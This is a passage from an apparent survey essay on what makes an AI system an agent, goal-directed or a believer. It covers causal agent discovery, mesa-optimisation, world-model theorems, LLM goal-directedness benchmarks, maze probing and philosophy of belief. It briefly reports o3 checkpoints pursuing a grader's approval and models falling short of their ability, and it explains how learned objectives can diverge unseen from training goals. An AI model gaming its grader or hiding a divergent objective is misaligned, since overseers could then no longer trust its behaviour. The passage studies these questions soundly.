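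Each of the three conditions (generating actions, modelling outcomes and adapting) comes in degrees. A reactive system chooses its actions from the current reading alone, a stateful one uses a running summary of the situation, and an epistemic one draws on flexible knowledge and beliefs. A system's model of outcomes may contain only correlations, or it may also cover the effects of interventions or even what would have happened otherwise. A system may adapt by using context, by updating its parameters, or by reflecting on its strategy. Miehling and colleagues place five systems on these scales:

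| System | Generating actions | Modelling outcomes | Adapting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Reactive | None | None |
| Driverless car | Stateful | Interventions | Through context |
| Robotic gripper | Stateful | Interventions | Through parameters |
| Language model | Stateful | Correlations | Through context |
| Human | Epistemic | Counterfactuals | Through reflection |

The gripper clearly adapts, because when part of it becomes less responsive to commands, it changes its policy to make up for some of the loss. The car is a less clear example, because driving more slowly in the rain may only be part of a fixed rule. To count as adapting, the car has to detect that braking now has less effect and adjust for that.

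The entry for language models may still suit a plain language model, but it is too low for the best language-model agents. The agents that Toh and colleagues tested were given tools with meaningless names, so they couldn't rely on correlations between name and function and had to learn what the tools did by using them. That is learning from interventions, so a coding agent belongs with the car in the column for modelling outcomes. Miehling and colleagues allow for this, arguing that tools, memory and interaction can give a whole system more agency than any of its parts.

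It is less clear that such agents adapt through reflection. Miehling and colleagues give switching from trial and error to reasoning by rules as one example of reflection. Toh and colleagues' agents could have done this by tracing the cycle of names, but they generally didn't.

### Labels, degrees and designers

MacDermott and colleagues object that someone has to decide by hand which variables are mechanisms. We can draw essentially the same causal model of a mouse with or without mechanism variables, and the algorithm finds an agent only in the version with them. Ryan Carey, commenting on the forum post *Discovering Agents* (zac_kenton, 2022), likewise found that the definition works well on diagrams whose variables are already neatly divided.

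Repeated trials give a partial answer, because a change to a mechanism applies to every trial rather than just one. But we still have to decide how long a trial is. For a coding agent, it could be a single command, a task or a whole deployment. Depending on that choice, a warning that arrives halfway through a task could be information about a new mechanism or just another event within the trial.

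MacDermott and colleagues also object to the yes-or-no verdict. The algorithm draws an arrow for any difference in the decision rule, however small. The size of the difference is more informative. Both o3 checkpoints would probably count as pursuing the grader's approval, but the two copies of the early checkpoint differed by 16 percentage points and those of the late one by 78.

The full procedure would also take a lot of computation. With 20 binary variables, testing whether one variable affects another could mean trying all 2¹⁸ = 262,144 settings of the other 18, and there are 380 ordered pairs to test. Zac Kenton suggested on the forum that merging variables could reduce the computation. He expected that merging would not change the answer to whether there is any agent at all, but had no results to show this. The paper, however, accepts that merging variables may affect whether the algorithm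 finds agents.

The most serious objection is that including designers makes the definition too broad. A hammer never adapts, but its makers would have shaped it differently if nails were different, so the hammer and its makers together pass. This is harmless as long as the description includes the makers. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a thermometer. If the model includes the blueprint, the thermometer and whether the reading is correct, their algorithm labels the blueprint as a decision. If the model leaves out the blueprint, the algorithm labels the thermometer as a decision aimed at correct readings. They find this reasonable, because someone did decide to make that kind of thermometer. But a reader who saw only the smaller model could easily take the thermometer itself for an agent.

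There is still a good reason to include the process that creates a system: testing only the finished system could miss how that process adapts. A content recommender may push its users towards extreme views because this makes their clicks easier to predict. One proposed remedy is to reward the recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that changing those opinions brings no extra reward. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers often build such a model from data on earlier users' behaviour. If recommendations changed people's opinions differently, the data would be different, and training would produce a different recommender. The whole process therefore adapts to how recommendations change people's opinions, even though the finished recommender may not.

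## Definitions that ask for planning, world models and represented goals

We can test whether a goal predicts a system's behaviour, or whether the system would adapt, without knowing how it works inside. Definitions that require planning, world models or represented goals depend on what causes the behaviour, so they can classify two systems differently even if their behaviour is always identical.

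Two robots could deliver post in a building with 100 rooms using different methods. The first, a planner, has a map. Given a destination, it compares possible routes and takes the shortest. The second has a table with 10,000 entries, one for each combination of current room and destination, each naming the next room to enter. If an engineer filled in the table by running the planner on every combination, both robots would make the same journeys. They would also get the same MEG score, because MEG depends only on behaviour.

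The robots stop behaving alike if the building changes in a way the table doesn't cover. A table for every combination of 20 doors being open or locked would need about 10 billion entries, whereas the planner only has to mark the locked doors on its map. Good performance in a large and changing world is therefore some evidence that a system isn't using a table, though it doesn't prove that the system plans.

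### Search by an explicit objective

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside it. The planner meets this definition because it compares routes by length. The table doesn't, although an optimiser produced it. Similarly, a bottle cap keeps water in because a person searched for a design that would, but the cap doesn't do any searching itself.

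Training is also a search, through possible settings of a network's parameters. It may produce a network that only applies rules of thumb, or one that does some searching of its own, which Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimiser. The programmers choose the score used in training, but they don't choose the objective inside the network, which is whatever worked well during training. Suppose training rewards a network for reaching doors in mazes, and all the doors are red. A network that looks for doors and one that looks for red things will do equally well. In a maze with blue doors and other objects that are red, they will go to different places.

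This is why the internal objective matters for safety, and why behaviour during training can't reveal it. But the definition is hard to apply unless a programmer wrote the search. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, part of the same work, points out that the best Go and chess programs of the time relied on hand-written tree search, and suggests that a network without one would plausibly have to learn something similar to play chess well. AlphaGo's policy network plays well without an external search, but its results don't show whether it searches internally or is just extremely good at recognizing patterns.

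It is also unclear what "explicitly represented" means for a neural network, since its objective isn't written in any line of code. Hubinger and colleagues assume a system that searches will have a coherent objective, but they acknowledge search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for having one.

### Ngo's six properties

In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed six properties that together make a system goal-directed:

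- Self-awareness: it understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world.
- Planning: it considers many possible courses of action, including long ones.
- Consequentialism: it chooses between plans by the value of their outcomes.
- Scale: effects that are far away or far in the future can change its choices.
- Coherence: the whole system works towards the plan it judges best.
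- Flexibility: it changes its plans when circumstances change.

Planning and consequentialism together resemble the search that Hubinger and colleagues describe. But Ngo was uneasy about explicit objectives and relied on whether the system represents the value of its choices. All six properties come in degrees, and a system can be goal-directed without fully having every one. People, for example, often act from habit or refuse to do something regardless of the outcome.

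Of the traits on Ngo's list, the planning robot has planning and consequentialism but little self-awareness or scale. The robot that follows a table has neither planning nor consequentialism because it never considers alternatives, even though its journeys look just as purposeful. The two robots therefore differ by degree on Ngo's list.

### Internal states as beliefs

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, look inside a system without requiring any search. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the true state of the world is hidden and the system only gets signals about it.) Their test has four steps:

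1. Describe the system as a machine whose internal state changes with each input and determines its output.
2. Propose an interpretation: a hidden world, a reward, and a map that assigns each internal state a set of probabilities about that world.
3. Check that every input changes the internal state so that the new probabilities are the ones Bayes' rule requires.
4. Check that the output is always the best action given those probabilities.

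Their example comes from a 1978 paper by Sondik. The machine's internal state is a single number, which we interpret as the probability that the hidden world is in state 1 rather than state 2. If the number starts at 0.5, one kind of signal raises it to 0.648 and the other lowers it to 0.12. A second signal of the latter kind lowers it to 0.105. The machine gives one output while the number is at least 0.1188 and the other output below that, so the second signal changes its output. The machine passes the test with just an update rule and a cut-off because someone else worked out the best policy in advance.

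The table robot also passes, because we can interpret its current room as a belief that it is in that room, and it always takes the best next step given that belief. The planner passes under the same interpretation. Biehl and Virgo require beliefs to be consistent, not correct, so a machine can pass even if its interpretation describes a world quite unlike the real one.

This freedom brings back Shah's problem that any behaviour fits some goal. For any deterministic machine, we can let the "hidden world" be a copy of the machine's own internal state and set the reward to 1 for whatever the machine does in that state and 0 for anything else. The machine's beliefs are then always right and its actions always optimal, so it passes. Under more natural interpretations, most real systems fail, because the definition requires them to follow Bayes' rule exactly and they only approximate it. Knowing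 that a system passes is therefore of little use unless we also know under which interpretation. Biehl and Virgo accept this, since they apply the word "agent" to the machine and its interpretation as a pair. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), a later paper in the same line of research, interprets only external behaviour, which would make the two robots indistinguishable.

### When a system must contain a world model

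Researchers use "world model" for many things. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists learned simulators and video generators among them, and adds that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a model of the world. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, use the term more precisely, for a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state of the environment to another. They prove that any system that can reach enough different goals must contain such estimates. The proof rests on these assumptions:

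- The environment has finitely many states, and the system can get from any state to any other. It has at least two actions to choose from, and their effects have fixed probabilities.
- The system always sees the full state of the environment. Its policy takes a goal as input and involves no randomness.
- The goals are sequences of up to n subgoals, such as "go to room 12, then press the button", or a choice between such sequences.
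- For each goal, the system's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

If P is the true probability that an action has a certain result, we can then calculate an estimate P̂ from the policy alone, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For example, suppose a robot has to push a stiff door that opens 70% of the time. We let it choose between two goals for its next ten pushes: opening the door more than r times, or at most r times. If r is 6, "more than 6" has a 65% chance of success, so a perfect robot chooses that. If r is 7, "at most 7" has a 62% chance, so the robot switches. We can infer from the switch alone that the door opens with a probability between about 0.65 and 0.74.

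Longer goals give better estimates. For this door, the formula guarantees an error of at most 0.1 if a perfect robot can handle 43 subgoals, or if a robot half as successful can handle 85. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of a system that pursues only immediate results may reveal nothing about the probabilities. They also extracted models from systems trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of subgoals, even though every system failed completely at some goals.

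The theorem doesn't show that a system plans. A large enough table that lists the best action for every combination of goal and history would meet all the assumptions. We could work out the door's probability from its entries, although the table never predicts anything. Richens and colleagues make the same distinction, proving that the policy encodes a world model but not that the system uses it. The theorem also doesn't show that a system has goals when nobody gives it one, because the theorem assumes that goals are inputs. It doesn't apply to AlphaGo's policy network, because that network plays for only one goal.

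The theorem assumes full observation, which is a serious limit because real systems rarely observe everything around them. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to systems that observe only part of their environment. Richens and colleagues also compare their theorem with an earlier one by Richens and Everitt, which shows that systems that adapt to many changes in their environment must have learned what causes what. Reaching many goals in a fixed environment doesn't always require this, so a demanding version of Kenton and colleagues' adaptation test would reveal more about what a system has learned.

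### Separating effort from ability

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* measures how fully a model uses the abilities it has, with the formula

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result).

Suppose choosing blocks at random gives a 15 cm tower, a model's abilities would allow an 18 cm tower, and the model builds a 17 cm one. Its score is 2/3.

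The difficult part is estimating the result at full ability. Everitt and colleagues broke each task into parts and tested the model on each part separately. For example, they asked a model only to estimate the heights of blocks and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size but always chose the blocks that seemed tallest.

| Task | What the model had to do | Abilities tested separately |
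|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure blocks with an inaccurate instrument and stack the two tallest | Estimating heights |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Thinking of arrangements, evaluating them and choosing one |
| Plan and execute | Also build the towers, despite random slips and distracting text | The same, and building |
| Combined | Do all this without knowing the heights | All of these |

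The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with three to five blocks and 30 runs per setting. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, but most models fell clearly short of full goal-directedness on some tasks. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and carried on without doing it. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building when building was the whole task, but no better than the others at planning and building together, so their scores were lower.

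The length of the conversation didn't explain the drop. Encouragement helped Gemini 2.0 Flash somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse, but even when encouraged it performed well below its estimated ability. Everitt and colleagues left out reasoning models, which often invented the environment's replies. The models they tested are now several generations old, so their scores are out of date, though the method still applies.

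A model with a low score may still have goals. Developers may have trained it to finish quickly or keep its answers short, and either aim would conflict with measuring a block ten times. The score also depends only on behaviour, so a lookup table that gave the same answers as a planner would get the same score.

### Probing a model in a maze

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025, on text maps of square grids with walls and a goal. The model could see the whole grid and chose one step at a time. The 300 grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from completely open to mazes, and the model had ten runs on each.

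Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly change performance. This suggests that the model was responding to the layout of the task and not to accidental features of particular grids. It also handled an intermediate goal, succeeding every time it needed a key to open a door.

The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. When a grid had two equally short routes and a useless key lay on one of them, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% on the same grids without a key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

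They trained probes, small programs that try to read a particular piece of information from a network's internal activity. One kind of probe identified the contents of about 70% of squares. It usually located the goal and the model's own position to within two squares, but it was poor at finding walls. Simpler probes did much worse (39.1% on 11 by 11 grids).

If the model is acting on a slightly wrong map, some of its mistakes may be sensible moves on that map. The researchers therefore calculated the best moves on both the real grid and the map the probe decoded.

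| Grid | Model's moves that were best on the real grid | Model's moves that were best on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% |
| 9 × 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% |
| 13 × 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% |

On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. The researchers take this as evidence that many failures came from an inaccurate map and not from a lack of goal-directedness. That seems too generous to me, because two of the four moves in an open grid usually lead closer to the goal, so a wrong move will often be right by luck on a slightly different map. Many moves that were wrong on the decoded map were also right on the real grid, from 86.6% on the smallest grids to 61.1% on the largest. In those cases, the model apparently had information that the probe missed.

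The fit improved when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the model and the goal. They take this as a sign that the model plans under uncertainty, but the extra positions alone could also explain the improvement, because a move is more likely to suit one of ten positions than a single one.

Another probe tried to decode the model's next ten moves. It got the next move right 41.5% of the time before the model had written out any reasoning, and 66.5% of the time afterwards. Before the reasoning, it got all of the next five moves right in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. So the probe found some information about later moves, but not much. Random guessing is a weak comparison, because a path across a grid often repeats the same move several times in a row.

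The model always saw the whole grid, so the experiment didn't test whether it can keep track of things it can't see. The researchers tried hiding parts of the grid, but dropped that version because GPT-OSS-20B and even GPT-5.1-Thinking kept returning to places they had already been.

### Why decoding a goal doesn't show that the system uses it

A probe that finds the goal's position in a language model may be reading information that plays no part in choosing the next move. Similarly, a driverless car might store its passenger's name for the receipt, and we could decode the name from the car's memory even though it has no effect on the steering. The maze experiment particularly runs this risk because the prompt included the goal's position, and the model may simply have kept a trace of its input. It would help to know whether a probe can find a useless key's position just as easily.

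If a network stores a maze's walls and corridors, a large enough probe could also calculate the shortest route itself, even if the network never does. Arghal and colleagues checked for this by comparing probes of different sizes. The largest didn't do consistently better, which suggests that the probes weren't solving the mazes.

To show that a system uses a representation, we have to change the representation and see how the system's behavior changes. For the maze, we would leave the prompt alone, edit only the stored position of the goal, and check whether the model heads for the new position. It should do so on many grids, and equally large edits to irrelevant information should leave its moves unchanged. Researchers did a similar experiment on a small network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. When they edited its representation of the board, its predicted moves changed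 to suit the edited board. This shows that the network uses a representation of the board, but not that it has the goal of winning.

The maze researchers similarly ran the model on two versions of a grid that differed in the position of either the goal or the model, and copied internal activity from one run into the other. Copying a single layer never changed the move (0 of 456 attempts), but copying all layers always did. Where both versions had the same best move, copying left the move unchanged in all 144 cases.

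The 456 failures don't show that the model ignores the goal's position, because other layers may hold the same information. The successes don't isolate a represented goal. Copying every layer at the words that describe the grid is almost the same as giving the model a different grid, and copying every layer just before the answer is close to copying the other run's decision. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the model uses the map that the probe decodes.

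### Are these goals in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard object to probes as well as to MEG. They argue that we can't measure goal-directedness objectively by looking inside a system, partly because different systems can pursue the same goal by quite different internal means. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance.

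If we swap two units in a network together with all their connections, the network behaves exactly as before, but its weights are in a different order. A classifier that compares lists of weights can therefore easily miss what two networks have in common. This is a problem for a universal detector that reads goals from weights, but not for studying one system at a time. Arghal and colleagues avoided it by reading one model's activity while it worked.

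A harder objection to answer is that what a system represents may fit more than one goal. If cheese is the only yellow thing around, a mouse that searches for anything yellow will always end up with cheese, though nothing inside it would stand for cheese as such. In the same way, the position that a probe decodes in the maze fits several goals, including "reach the goal square", "go to the letter G" and "do what the prompt asks". Changing the environment can rule out some of these, but it may not leave exactly one. "Reach the goal square" doesn't explain why the model went for useless keys, and adding "collect keys too" doesn't explain why it left the key behind in 83% of the runs without a door.

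Even so, anyone who counts will get the same 17%. In Everitt and colleagues' experiments, the models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and in a similar order on a separate test of whether they would rebuild a tower that kept falling down. This consistency would be surprising if the scores reflected only how the experimenters had modelled one task, though all of these tasks involved blocks. I think Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the name we give a goal depends partly on us, but wrong to extend this to everything we measure about it.

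Rajcic and Søgaard also draw on biology to question whether a goal has to be represented. They cite a study by El-Gaby and colleagues in which mice learned to track their progress through a task, and infer that an animal can reach a goal without representing it explicitly. If so, a strict reading of Hubinger and colleagues' definition could exclude some animals that are obviously looking for food.

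### The seven systems

The verdicts below are estimates based on how each kind of system works. Biehl and Virgo's test isn't included because its verdict depends heavily on the chosen interpretation.

| System | Does it search by a represented objective? | Which of Ngo's properties does it have? |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | None |
| AlphaGo's policy network | Unknown; nobody built a search into it | None clearly, unless it has learned to plan |
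| Driverless car | Yes, if it compares manoeuvres before choosing one | Most, but with little self-awareness or scale |
| Plain language model | Not by design | None that lasts from one text to another |
| Chat assistant | Sometimes, when it compares options in writing | Some planning and self-awareness |
| Coding agent | Yes, when it tries out several solutions | Most, usually within one task |
| Group of agents | Yes, if a lead agent compares plans | Most, but coherence depends on the members |

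Whether the coding agent counts as searching depends on whether we treat it as the network alone or include the files and conversation it works with. Codex may write a fix, run the tests, see that two still fail and try another fix. That is a search through possible changes, with the number of failing tests as the objective, but much of it takes place in the files and the conversation. If we look only at the network, we may find no search. In Beckmann and Butlin's example, Claude had "rabbit" ready before it began the line, so a network can prepare an ending in advance. Under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, this would count as search only if the network also compared "rabbit" with other possible endings.

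## When a system counts as having beliefs and desires

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, thought that a thermostat has beliefs. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he gave it three: the room is too cold, the room is too hot, and the room is OK. Its goal is for the room to be OK. McCarthy admitted that nobody needs these beliefs to understand a thermostat, and compared them to the numbers 0 and 1. Someone who dealt only with empty sets and sets of one thing wouldn't need numbers, but a number system without 0 and 1 would be more complicated. Similarly, a theory of belief for complicated machines is simpler if it covers thermostats too.

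According to McCarthy, we may ascribe a belief to a machine if doing so expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. The ascription is useful if it helps us understand, predict, repair or improve the machine. All seven test systems would probably qualify. Later accounts are stricter and differ mainly on whether the right behaviour is enough or the system must also contain the right kind of state.

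### Beliefs as patterns in behaviour

According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) stress in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that this condition is undemanding. It allows very simple creatures to have beliefs and doesn't require intelligence or consciousness.

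On the pure version, being interpretable in this way is enough, so even a thermometer might believe that it is 18° and want to display that temperature. The supplemented version adds a background condition to exclude such cases. *AI Wellbeing* gives Dennett as an example, because he requires that attributing beliefs to a system explain it better than describing its physics or design does. Under that condition, a thermostat is borderline at best, as it was for Orseau and colleagues.

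Dispositionalism identifies beliefs and desires with tendencies to act. On Robert Stalnaker's version, to want something is to tend to act in ways that would bring it about if your beliefs were true. To believe something is to tend to act in ways that would satisfy your desires if that belief, along with your others, were true. Each definition uses the other, so we have to attribute beliefs and desires together.

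Suppose a candle heats a thermostat's sensor to 25° while the room is at 15°. The thermostat turns the heating off, which would help keep the room at 20° if it really were at 25°. The thermostat therefore acts as if it wants the room at 20° and falsely believes it is at 25°. On similar grounds, *AI Wellbeing* accepts that simple reinforcement learning programs have beliefs and desires, provided they respond to changes in ways that promote their goals.

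Eric Schwitzgebel's wider form of dispositionalism also counts tendencies to have conscious experiences. A person who believes that the last train has gone tends to walk home, and to feel surprise if a train pulls in. A system with the right behaviour but no experience would be a borderline believer. On a related theory of desire, wanting something means being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to have happened, so a system without consciousness would have no desires.

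### Beliefs as states inside the system

Representationalists require a believer to have an internal state that stands for the thing believed. Jerry Fodor required that such states can be true or false (or, for desires, satisfied or unsatisfied), that they cause behaviour, and that they mostly obey the generalizations of everyday psychology. For example, someone who wants a drink and believes there is water in the kitchen will, other things being equal, go to the kitchen. The bent metal strip in an old thermostat causes behaviour, and we could call its state true or false, but it fails the last condition because it doesn't combine with other beliefs to produce new ones.

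Fred Dretske asked how a state could be about anything in the first place. As Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Dretske began with information. Against suitable background conditions, a state S carries the information that p if and only if

P(p | S) = 1.

Taken alone, this definition makes error impossible. If S can occur when p is false, the probability of p given S is less than 1, so S doesn't carry the information that p. Beliefs can be false, so Dretske added a learning period. A state represents that p if it carried the information that p at the end of that period, and it misrepresents if it later occurs when p is false.

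Networks with frozen weights suit this definition unusually well because their learning period has a definite end. Li and colleagues' probes could read the state of each square from the activity of Othello-GPT, a small network that predicts Othello moves, with an error rate of only 1.7%. If an internal state was correlated with a particular square being black when training ended, and it now occurs when that square is white, the network misrepresents the board. Strictly, Dretske requires that the state make p certain, which few states in a trained network are likely to do. Some later theorists require only that the state raise the probability of p.

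In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske gave a different reason for denying that the thermostat has beliefs. Its metal strip has the job of indicating temperature only because people assigned it that job, so the candle produces an error only relative to our purposes. A belief gets its job through the system's own learning. Nobody assigned jobs to Othello-GPT's internal states, since training selected them. One might object that training selected them for predicting the next token, not for representing anything. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world can be a means to prediction. For example, representing some physics helps a model predict the words of a physics textbook.

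Donald Davidson set the strictest requirement for having beliefs. In *Thought and Talk* (1975) and *Rational Animals* (1982), he argued that only a creature with language can have beliefs, because having beliefs requires having the concept of belief. If you believe there is a coin in your pocket and then find the pocket empty, you are surprised, and on Davidson's view surprise involves realizing that your earlier belief was false. To realize this, you have to understand the difference between how things are and how you believed them to be. Davidson thought we get that understanding only by communicating with others about a shared world.

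This requirement excludes dogs, infants and driverless cars. A coding agent that writes "I assumed the test covered this case, but it doesn't" uses the distinction between what it assumed and what is true. It is harder to tell whether the agent understands that distinction, because its training text contains many examples of people correcting themselves, which it may be imitating.

The verdicts below are estimates. They leave out Schwitzgebel's account because, under it, any system here that isn't conscious is at most a borderline believer.

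| System | Interpretationism, supplemented | Dispositionalism, behaviour only | Fodor's conditions | Dretske's conditions | Davidson's conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Borderline | Arguably | No | No | No |
| AlphaGo's policy network | Yes, during a game | Yes, during a game | Unknown | Possibly | No |
| Driverless car | Arguably | Yes | Partly | For what it learned to recognize | No |
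| Plain language model | No, for lack of lasting desires | No, for the same reason | Possibly for beliefs | Probably | Doubtful |
| Chat assistant | Probably | Probably | Open | Probably | Open |
| Coding agent | Yes | Yes | Yes, if its notes count | Probably | Open |
| Group of agents | Yes, if there is a shared plan | Yes, if there is a shared plan | Yes, if shared notes count | Through its members | Open |

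A plain language model is harder to classify. In an example from Anthropic, such a model continues a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants too. To write what David does next, the model has to represent what both of them want and what Linda doesn't know, but representing David's desire for the job is different from wanting the job.

### The argument for language agents

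*AI Wellbeing*, by Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, argues that almost all the main theories of belief and desire imply that some existing AI systems have both. Its main examples are the language-model agents that Park and colleagues placed in a simulated town, Smallville, in 2023. Each agent starts with a description of its job, relationships and goals. The program records the agent's observations as English sentences in a "memory stream". The language model (GPT-3.5) rates how important each memory is, draws general conclusions from the important ones, and uses them to write a plan for the day, which the agent can revise as things happen.

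One agent's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited everyone in town, asked what they would like to do there, and worked the answers into its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply each theory to this case. An interpretationist would find little besides the goal of a party that unifies these conversations. A dispositionalist would note that the agent tended to act in ways that would bring about a good party if its observations were correct. A follower of Fodor would point to the sentences in the agent's memory stream, which can be true or false, affect its behaviour, and lead to the actions we would expect from someone who believed and wanted those things. These sentences are in English, which serves as the agents' language of thought.

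Two theories don't give this result so easily. Schwitzgebel's requires consciousness for full belief. Psychofunctionalism defines belief by its role in the best scientific theory of human cognition, and a language agent's internal organization may be too different from ours to qualify. Currie denies in *Why We Cannot Empathize With ChatGPT* that GPT-4o has typical beliefs and desires of the human kind. That could well be true, but GPT-4o might still have beliefs of another kind. Philosophers have long objected that psychofunctionalism is chauvinistic because it excludes that possibility.

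A critic can also accept the theories but deny that the agents satisfy them. The weakest step in the argument seems to be the one from a stored sentence to a desire. The memory stream contains a sentence such as "You desire to plan a party", and the language model works out what a person with that desire would do. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine a novelist who fixes each character's beliefs and desires in advance and then reasons, scene by scene, about what the character would do. The two processes are much alike, so if the agents have desires, it is hard to see why the novelist's characters don't.

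Their reply uses the example of a marionette, which can behave in very complex ways, though every explanation of its movements involves the puppeteer's thoughts about those movements. They suggest that a system really has beliefs and desires only if we can explain its behaviour without mentioning someone else's mental states about that behaviour. This condition excludes the novelist's characters. It also excludes Microsoft, because when Microsoft sues Google, a lawyer files the papers while thinking about what Microsoft is doing.

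The condition has consequences that they don't draw. If the lead agent in a group of language-model agents assigns the searches and has beliefs about what the group is doing, the group is a puppet like Microsoft, even though each member may be a believer. For a single agent, the result depends on whether the language model itself has thoughts about the character it writes. If it does, the character is a puppet and the model is the believer. If the model has no mental states, there is no puppeteer, and the character meets the condition.

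Critics can also deny that the sentences in the file mean anything. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that a model's outputs would have literal meaning only if the model had certain intentions, which it can't plausibly have. If they are right, the conclusions an agent writes into its memory are neither true nor false, and Fodor's first condition fails. Lederman and Mahowald reason in the opposite direction, from meaning to mental states. Language models sometimes coin names for new things, and these names can't have inherited their reference from human text. One simple explanation is that the models have beliefs, desires and intentions. Goldstein and Levinstein mention that a model's words might instead have meaning because the model belongs to our linguistic community, whatever its psychology. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject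 a similar reply, that deference to other speakers can replace intentions.

Grace Helton argues that you believe something only if you ought to give it up in the face of strong contrary evidence. She adds that you can't be obliged to do what you are unable to do, so belief requires the ability to change your mind. A model with frozen weights may seem to lack this ability, and therefore to lack beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that models do learn within a conversation, for example by improving after they see a few worked examples. On this view, a model may have beliefs in its current activity even if the information stored in its fixed weights doesn't count as belief.

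Goldstein has since become more cautious. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, he and Levinstein find strong evidence that language models represent the world but call the evidence about desires inconclusive. They think that a coding agent's work is naturally described in terms of beliefs about the code, a desire to satisfy the user and a plan. But they list three complications:

- The user supplies the goal.
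- The agent starts each session with no memory of the last.
- Training gives it what the philosopher Raphaël Millière calls shallow tendencies, which depend on the prompt and may not add up to one coherent set of goals.

The worry about coherence is the hardest to answer. The memory problem is the least serious, since a scaffold can save notes between sessions, as Smallville's did from day to day. If a supplied goal can't be a desire, it is unclear whether an employee who takes on a task from a manager can desire to complete it.

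A more general doubt is that fluent language makes us see beliefs where there are none. Users in the 1960s credited ELIZA, a very simple chatbot, with understanding. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever reply that this impression soon fades with ELIZA but survives long conversations with current models. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, answer that consistent dialogue doesn't show that the impression is correct, and might only strengthen the illusion. This answer begs the question against interpretationists, who hold that believing is nothing more than behaving in ways that beliefs explain well. It has more force against anyone who treats behaviour as evidence of an internal state.

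### Four standards for finding a belief in a network

Someone who thinks that beliefs are internal states needs a way to recognize one. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four standards in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* summarizes:

- **Accuracy.** The representations should be true where we would expect the system to have true beliefs.
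- **Coherence.** They should fit together. If the system represents a sentence as true, it should represent the sentence's negation as false.
- **Uniformity.** They should occur across the different subjects that the system has beliefs about. A signal that tracks truth only for sentences about cities isn't enough.
- **Use.** The system should typically draw on them in producing its output.

An earlier paper by the same two philosophers, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, supplies an example of a failure. Azaria and Mitchell had trained probes to tell from a model's internal activity whether a sentence was true. The probes did well on simple statements. Levinstein and Herrmann then tested such probes on the same kind of statement with a "not" in it, and they did badly. A probe that tracked belief should give probabilities that satisfy

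P(s) + P(not s) = 1,

at least roughly. One that gives 0.9 to "Paris is the capital of France" and 0.8 to "Paris is not the capital of France" is detecting something else, perhaps that the sentence resembles familiar true ones. This is a failure of coherence, and it would have stayed hidden if the researchers had looked only at accuracy.

Othello-GPT does better. The low error rate of the probes is evidence of accuracy, and the effect of editing its board representation is evidence of use. But the network was trained on only one game, so we can't test uniformity. Grammar gives a simpler test of use. After "I ate these", a language model should assign a higher probability to "apples" than to "apple". If researchers edit its representation of "these" from plural to singular and "apple" becomes more likely, the model was using that representation.

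A failed probe doesn't show that a model lacks beliefs, because another probe might find them. Goldstein and Levinstein report that Herrmann and Levinstein consider the evidence so far inconclusive. They also suggest that, to have beliefs, a model might need to somehow mark claims as true or false and use those marks to determine what it writes, because it could represent a claim without believing it, as we do when we consider a rumour.

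### When the answers change with the prompt

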